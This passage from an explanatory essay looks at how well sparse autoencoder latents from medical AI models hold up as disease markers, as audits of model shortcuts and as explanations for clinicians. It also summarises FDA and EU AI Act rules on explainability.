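where p is the probability of the disease and c is the latent's activation in standard deviations. The odds ratio, e^β, is the factor by which the odds of disease rise when c rises by 1. A latent for cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) had an odds ratio of 2.45 for liver cancer. A patient with a 1% risk would have a risk of about 2.4% if the latent were one standard deviation higher.

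With 604,185 pairs, about 30,000 would pass a 5% test by chance. The team therefore divided 0.05 by the number of pairs and required a p-value below 8.28 × 10⁻⁸. This left 4,463 associations involving 397 latents, which the team tested again in three other groups of patients without retraining anything:

| Patients | Number | Associations tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Stanford patients | 3,667 | 4,463 | 69.3% |
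| A community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 74.3% |
| Mayo Clinic, in other states | 6,085 | 3,109 | 54.7% |

The Mayo Clinic figure leaves out the laboratory latents because most patients there had no recorded results.

These rates depend on the number of patients as well as on whether the associations are real. The rate was higher at the community hospital than in the held-out Stanford group, probably because the hospital had almost five times as many patients. Differences in record-keeping can also prevent replication. A latent for metastatic cancer had 32 associations, of which about 80% replicated in each of the first two groups and none at the Mayo Clinic. Holland and colleagues suspect that the Mayo Clinic's hospitals assign diagnosis codes differently.

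The analysis also treats repeated scans of one patient as independent, which makes the p-values too small. The Mayo Clinic group had 14,199 scans from 6,085 patients. In the worst case, where repeat scans add no information, an association that barely passed the test in that group (p = 0.024) would have a true p-value of about 0.14. Most of the strong associations would remain significant after a correction, but some of the 54.7% might not.

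### What replication can't rule out

Replication in another hospital makes chance an unlikely explanation and rules out some quirks of the first hospital's data. But neither replication nor splitting one hospital's data rules out a confounder that both groups share. For example, some of Glyph's latents respond to tubes and drains, which sick patients get in every hospital.

| Claim about a latent | Does replication support it? |
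|---|---|
| It predicts a later diagnosis | Yes, in similar patients |
| Its name is correct | No, a misnamed latent predicts equally well |
| A model uses it | No, the test doesn't change the latent |
| What it measures causes the disease | No, both may have another cause |

Even the first claim is uncertain, because the outcomes were diagnosis codes. A disease may have been present at the time of the scan but coded a year later, in which case the latent detected an existing disease instead of predicting a new one.

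Holland and colleagues tried to remove confounding by adjusting for age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking, alcohol use and up to ten other latents. They predicted each latent from these variables and tested whether the part these variables did not predict was still associated with the disease. In the original Stanford patients, 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (27%) remained. A latent for ascites (fluid in the abdomen) lost 54 of its 68 associations, which makes medical sense because cirrhosis causes both ascites and many of the later diseases.

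Some of the surviving associations may still be confounded. Holland and colleagues didn't want to adjust a latent for another version of itself, so they left out of the adjustment any latent whose correlation with the tested one was 0.35 or more. For the enlarged spleen latent, this rule left out liver disease, which can enlarge the spleen and also lead to liver cancer. The spleen latent still predicted liver cancer after the automatic adjustment, but the association weakened in a separate analysis that included cirrhosis. They report that the results are sensitive to the cutoff, and they don't claim that the surviving associations are causal.

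### Better than published markers, but better than a random direction?

For 21 diseases, the team used an AI agent to search 342,647 papers for risk markers and reconstructed 411 of these markers from the hospital records. Models using the markers had an average AUC of 0.749 on new patients. Adding ten latents for each disease raised the average to 0.774. The latents helped most with metabolic, blood and infectious diseases, and didn't help with dementia.

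The team also compared the latents with patients' earlier diagnosis codes. The codes produced 3.4 times as many associations, but only 49.1% of them replicated in the held-out Stanford patients, compared with 69.3% of the latents' associations. This comparison favors the latents somewhat, because the team had chosen the 141 diseases that the foundation models' embeddings predicted best.

Both comparisons suggest that scans and laboratory results contain useful information missing from the published markers and the codes. They don't show that an SAE is needed to extract it, because a plain probe on the full embeddings did at least as well overall. Replacing the embeddings with latents slightly reduced predictive accuracy.

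The main comparisons don't include random directions, which could do well. Suppose 20% of the variance in the CT embeddings lies along one direction that reflects how ill patients are in general. Suppose also that each standard deviation along it doubles the odds of a disease that follows 3% of 15,000 scans. By a rough calculation, about one random direction in five would then have a positive association with the disease that passes the team's threshold of 8.28 × 10⁻⁸. Many of these associations would replicate, because general illness predicts disease in every hospital.

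A random dictionary as sparse as Glyph's would probably do worse than this, though the random dictionaries in the comparison of six ECG models came fairly close to the trained ones. Repeating Glyph's whole analysis with a random dictionary would show how many of the 4,463 associations depend on what the SAE learned.

### Findings missing from the radiology reports

Gemini named each of Glyph's CT latents from the reports of patients with high and low activations, then used the name to sort 40 reports from other patients. It sorted at least 75% of the reports correctly for 52.5% of the latents. The other latents would be the most interesting if they represent things that radiologists don't routinely write down, but they may also be mixtures of several findings, or Gemini may have described them badly.

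One of these unnamed latents, I76, predicted sepsis and other infections. When radiologists looked at the scans that activated it most, they saw severely stretched bowel loops full of fluid. Sepsis is a plausible consequence, since earlier research links blocked bowels to bacteria escaping from the gut. Researchers would have dismissed I76 if they had only compared it with the reports, but its link to patient outcomes gave them a reason to examine it, and radiologists could then recognize what it showed.

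Another latent, I87, remains unexplained. It predicted 96 of the 141 diseases, and 52 of those associations remained after adjustment. Covering the area around the liver, the spleen and nearby veins in the scan lowered its activation most. It correlated with earlier gallbladder removal, but that didn't account for its predictions. Holland and colleagues suggest it may be a previously unrecognized sign of disease. Because it predicted so many diseases, it could also reflect general frailty that the adjustment didn't fully remove.

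### What a new experiment would add

None of these studies ran a new experiment to test a latent. Kendiukhov used existing CRISPRi data, Vilars and colleagues used an existing Xenium collection, and Holland and colleagues used old patient records. Existing data can provide a fair test if researchers set their predictions beforehand, as Glyph did for its three other groups of patients. But old records can't supply a diagnosis that nobody made or show what would have happened under a different treatment.

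A new study of I76 could fix the latent and a cutoff, enroll new patients with abdominal scans, and have doctors who don't know the activations diagnose sepsis by agreed criteria. It should also test a probe and the best direction from a random dictionary, both chosen in advance. If I76 did better than the random direction, that would be good evidence that the SAE had found a useful marker. Showing that the stretched bowel causes sepsis would require more, such as a trial of treatments that relieve the stretching.

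Laboratory researchers can test causes more directly. They could choose one of Geneformer's highly connected latents that has no annotation, predict which genes will change when they turn down the latent's top genes, and run the experiment to see whether their predictions are more accurate than shuffled ones. If so, the latent would have led them to a real relationship between genes, but they would still have to remove it from Geneformer to find out whether the model relies on it.

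## How much validation does each clinical use need?

The amount of validation a clinical use needs depends on which claim the user relies on, how much harm a false claim would do, and whether a later check would catch the mistake in time. A hospital searching a model for shortcuts and a radiologist reading an explanation beside a patient's X-ray need different evidence.

| Use | What must be true | Harm if it is false | Would a later check catch it? |
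|---|---|---|---|
| Finding shortcuts before deployment | The model uses the reported cue, and the search would have found any other serious one | A false alarm wastes time, but a missed shortcut reaches patients | A false alarm, yes; a miss, only if performance testing exposes it |
| Explaining one decision to a clinician | The named latents account for this patient's score, and their names fit this patient | The clinician trusts a wrong answer or rejects a right one | Rarely in time |
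| Repairing a model | The edit reduces reliance on the shortcut without spoiling other predictions | The hospital uses a model that it wrongly believes is fixed | Yes, with enough labelled patients of each kind |
| Proposing new disease markers | The marker predicts the disease in new patients | Researchers waste a follow-up study | Yes, before anyone uses the marker in care |

### Finding a shortcut, and finding none

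*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) argues that SAEs are better at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for than at detecting or changing concepts the user already has in mind. The main reason it gives is that an SAE produces a wide-ranging but manageable list of concepts without anyone specifying them first, which other methods are less equipped to do. The paper adds that researchers can then check a discovery without the SAE. Suppose a latent suggests that a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains. A radiologist can label the drains in 500 X-rays, and the team can compare the classifier's performance on X-rays with and without them. This check works even if the latent responds to only half the drains, but a hospital that used the same latent as a drain detector would miss the other half.

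Such checks catch false discoveries but not missed ones, because nobody can label a cue that the SAE never suggested. Suppose 30 of 100 models have a serious shortcut, and an audit finds it in 60% of those and never raises a false alarm. The audit catches 18 models and passes 82, of which 12 still have a serious shortcut. A clean result therefore lowers the risk of a serious shortcut only from 30% to about 15%. A hospital can act on a reported shortcut with little prior validation of the method, but it shouldn't be reassured by a clean report unless it knows how often the method finds similar shortcuts.

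An SAE may also be unnecessary for the discovery. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), one latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a period, and the human texts with a space. A plain probe for the same task also responded most strongly to punctuation when the team ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, so it would have revealed the same flaw in the dataset.

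In theory, SAEs have an advantage here because they can list several cues separately, whereas a plain probe mixes everything useful for the task into a single direction. That could matter for a classifier that uses drains, printed text and the lung border at once.

### Why simple probes are hard to beat

The main experiment in that paper tested SAEs on known concepts, using 113 yes-or-no text classification tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. For each task, the team chose the probe that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. They did this first with only ordinary probes to choose from, then with SAE probes added.

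An SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly when SAE probes were available. SAE probes also didn't help on average when the team made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one class rare, or giving up to half the examples the wrong label. Medical data often have these problems, and a dictionary of meaningful concepts might be expected to help with them.

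The SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 in French translations of the same texts. A latent trained on one hospital's notes might similarly fail on another hospital's abbreviations.

An uneven comparison could also have made SAE probes look more useful than they were. They beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last word. That figure rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could combine information from every word, and fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a good way to do so.

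Most of this happens because an SAE computes its latents from the activations, so they can't contain information about a concept that the activations lack. They could only make the information already there easier to use. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might help a probe only a little, so losing to a probe doesn't show that the latents are wrong. But a hospital that wants to detect a known finding should try a probe first. In the medical studies, too, raw units tracked ECG measurements better than latents did, and a plain probe predicted disease at least as well as Glyph's latents did.

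Later results are more mixed. Peng and colleagues cite newer work in which SAEs compare better with other methods at steering and at removing concepts from image generators, especially when efficiency is considered. They still describe discovery as the stronger use.

### Repairing a model without fully explaining it

The same caution applies to repairs, because a repair acts on a known concept. Peng and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (not the team that studied medical coding) that tested ways to make a language model mention a chosen concept. Prompting and further training worked better than raising the activation of an SAE latent. A hospital that already has labels for chest drains could balance the training data or adjust the classifier's scores. It should compare any SAE-based repair with these methods.

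Repairing a classifier doesn't require correctly named latents or a unique circuit. The repair succeeds if the classifier performs better on patients it misjudged because of the shortcut and no worse on everyone else. Two different sets of latents led to similar repairs of the chest-drain classifier, which doesn't count against either repair.

The difficulty is having enough patients. To estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, a team needs

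n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

patients in each group, roughly ten times the 25 in that experiment. The least common group, such as patients with a drain and no pneumothorax, will usually decide how long the study takes. The team should also test the model's other findings, since an edit that removes drains may damage the detection of feeding tubes.

### Proposing new disease markers

An SAE latent used as a new marker only has to predict disease in patients whose data weren't used to select it. Glyph's tests in other hospitals check this. It doesn't matter whether the original model used the latent or whether another SAE would have found it.

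Most evidence that SAEs are good at generating such hypotheses comes from outside medicine. Peng and colleagues summarize an earlier study, led by Movva, that looked for concepts that predict how many people engage with a news headline or which party a congressional speech comes from. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, prompted language models or raw text embeddings, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The summary lists no comparison with a random dictionary. Peng and colleagues' health applications are proposals.

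A false marker does little harm while it remains a hypothesis, though testing many of them could use up a laboratory's budget. Once doctors use a marker to decide who gets a scan or a drug, it needs the same evidence as any other diagnostic test.

### Explaining one decision to a clinician

Explanations of single decisions need the most validation, because a clinician may act on them within minutes. Later follow-up may show whether the diagnosis was right without showing whether the explanation was. Good average scores for latent names are also weaker evidence when an explanation lists several latents, because any of the names could be wrong. If each name fits 90% of the cases in which its latent is active, and errors are independent, all the names in a five-latent explanation will fit only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

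Metzger and colleagues are hopeful that SAEs can help clinicians trust medical language models, and suggest displaying latents in electronic health records. In their example, a model concludes that a patient has acute heart failure while latents for lung fluid and an enlarged heart are active. They consider the output more meaningful if latents for a raised NT-proBNP (a blood test for heart strain) and a weakly pumping heart are active too.

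But these latents might be active only because the chart mentions the results, which the clinician could read there. Showing that the model used the latents would require removing them for this patient and comparing the effect with a matched control.

Physicians may also name the same latent differently. Metzger and colleagues describe a latent that responds to chest pain, the ST segment of an ECG and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. One physician might call it "myocardial infarction", in which heart muscle has died, and another "unstable angina", in which it has not. Metzger and colleagues recommend keeping every rater's label and reporting how often raters agree, which seems wise. A clinician would then know that a name is uncertain, but not which name fits the patient.

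Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that existing explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. They caution against requiring explainability for clinical use and recommend rigorous internal and external validation of the model's performance as a more direct way to reach the same goals. They make this case "in the absence of suitable explainability methods", so a better method could change the conclusion. SAEs on clinical models came later and allow direct interventions, but no study discussed so far has shown that they explain individual decisions reliably.

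A related objection is that explanations can create false confidence. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Babic and colleagues, who wrote in *Science* in 2021 that after-the-fact explanations give "ersatz understanding" because the opaque model still makes the decision. Their objection applies most strongly to explanations that only imitate a model's outputs. SAEs use the model's own activations, but five plausible feature names could still give a clinician false confidence.

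In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should be made with models that are interpretable from the start. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be the model itself, and that any other explanation is wrong somewhere. She also disputed the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate.

An interpretable model is most convincing when its inputs have a clinical meaning, as blood pressure and age do. Individual pixels don't, so an interpretable X-ray model might first detect named findings, such as a visible lung border, and then combine them by a simple rule. A clinician could follow the rule, but the lung border detector might be responding to chest drains. This error is easier to test for than a misinterpreted SAE latent, because radiologists can label lung borders but nobody can label a latent's true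 meaning. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to find the concepts for such models, which would limit the SAE to discovery.

### Would good performance be enough?

If performance is what matters, a hospital could skip the explanation and test the model thoroughly in other hospitals. A hypothetical case shows how that could fail. Suppose a pneumothorax classifier has an AUC of 0.95 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.70 for those without, measured against the same healthy patients. If a share s of the cases have drains, the overall AUC is

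AUC = 0.95s + 0.70(1 − s)

Most cases in hospital archives come from patients already receiving treatment, so s is high everywhere:

| Test patients | Collapsed lungs with a drain | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Development hospital | 80% | 0.90 |
| First outside hospital | 76% | 0.89 |
| Second outside hospital | 80% | 0.90 |
| Third outside hospital | 84% | 0.91 |
| Emergency patients before treatment | 0% | 0.70 |

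The classifier passes external validation three times and then does badly on the patients who need it.

The best reply is that the hospitals tested the model on the wrong patients. Testing it on untreated emergency patients would have revealed the AUC of 0.70 even if nobody had thought of drains. Reviewing the model's mistakes can then reveal the cause, which is how a radiologist discovered the real drain problem without an SAE in the 2019 study that Oakden-Rayner led. I think the reply succeeds for this example, because "rigorous" validation has to include the patients for whom the hospital will use the model.

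Testing works less well when a shortcut helps with every available patient and fails only after something changes. For instance, hospitals might X-ray their sickest patients with a portable machine, and a classifier might learn to treat its images as a sign of disease. If the hospitals later used portable machines for everyone, the classifier would start to raise false alarms. Monitoring would detect the drop in accuracy, but only after it had affected some patients. An SAE might have given a warning beforehand if it had found the cue.

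The argument also depends on performance testing being much more common than it is. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in high-impact medical informatics journals include external validation. An SAE audit can't make up for missing external validation, because a model can use the right evidence and still use it badly.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI systems that count as medical devices. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is its draft guidance for manufacturers. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing this guidance is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

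The draft recommends describing a model in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one. That description covers the architecture, inputs and training, but two networks built the same way may rely on different cues. Test data should generally come from sites not used in development, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The draft also recommends reporting results separately for subgroups and describing disease severity in the test data, either of which could expose the drain problem.

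The FDA says explanations can increase transparency and users' confidence but could also "significantly mislead users" if poorly designed, so manufacturers should validate them "through appropriate testing". It doesn't specify in this passage whether the tests should measure faithfulness, users' understanding or both. It also doesn't ask for proof of mechanism, either here or in the section on describing models.

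Some decision-support software is exempt from device regulation. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). For this, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how developers built and validated the algorithm, along with the relevant facts about the patient, rather than an explanation of the model, according to National Law Review's list of the recommendations. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption excludes software that analyzes medical images, so it wouldn't cover a chest X-ray classifier.

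The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to regulating generative AI devices, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. MedTech Dive notes that the August 2026 discussion paper behind the proposal isn't policy.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, as published in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right covers listed uses such as emergency patient triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Neither article requires proof that an explanation matches the model's computation.

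*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that amendments to the Act in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the category. The European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement (2026) says the amendments keep the law's main provisions. Wery (2026) reports in *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* that they also remove some double regulation. This could affect how the Act applies to products that already have their own EU rules, such as medical devices.
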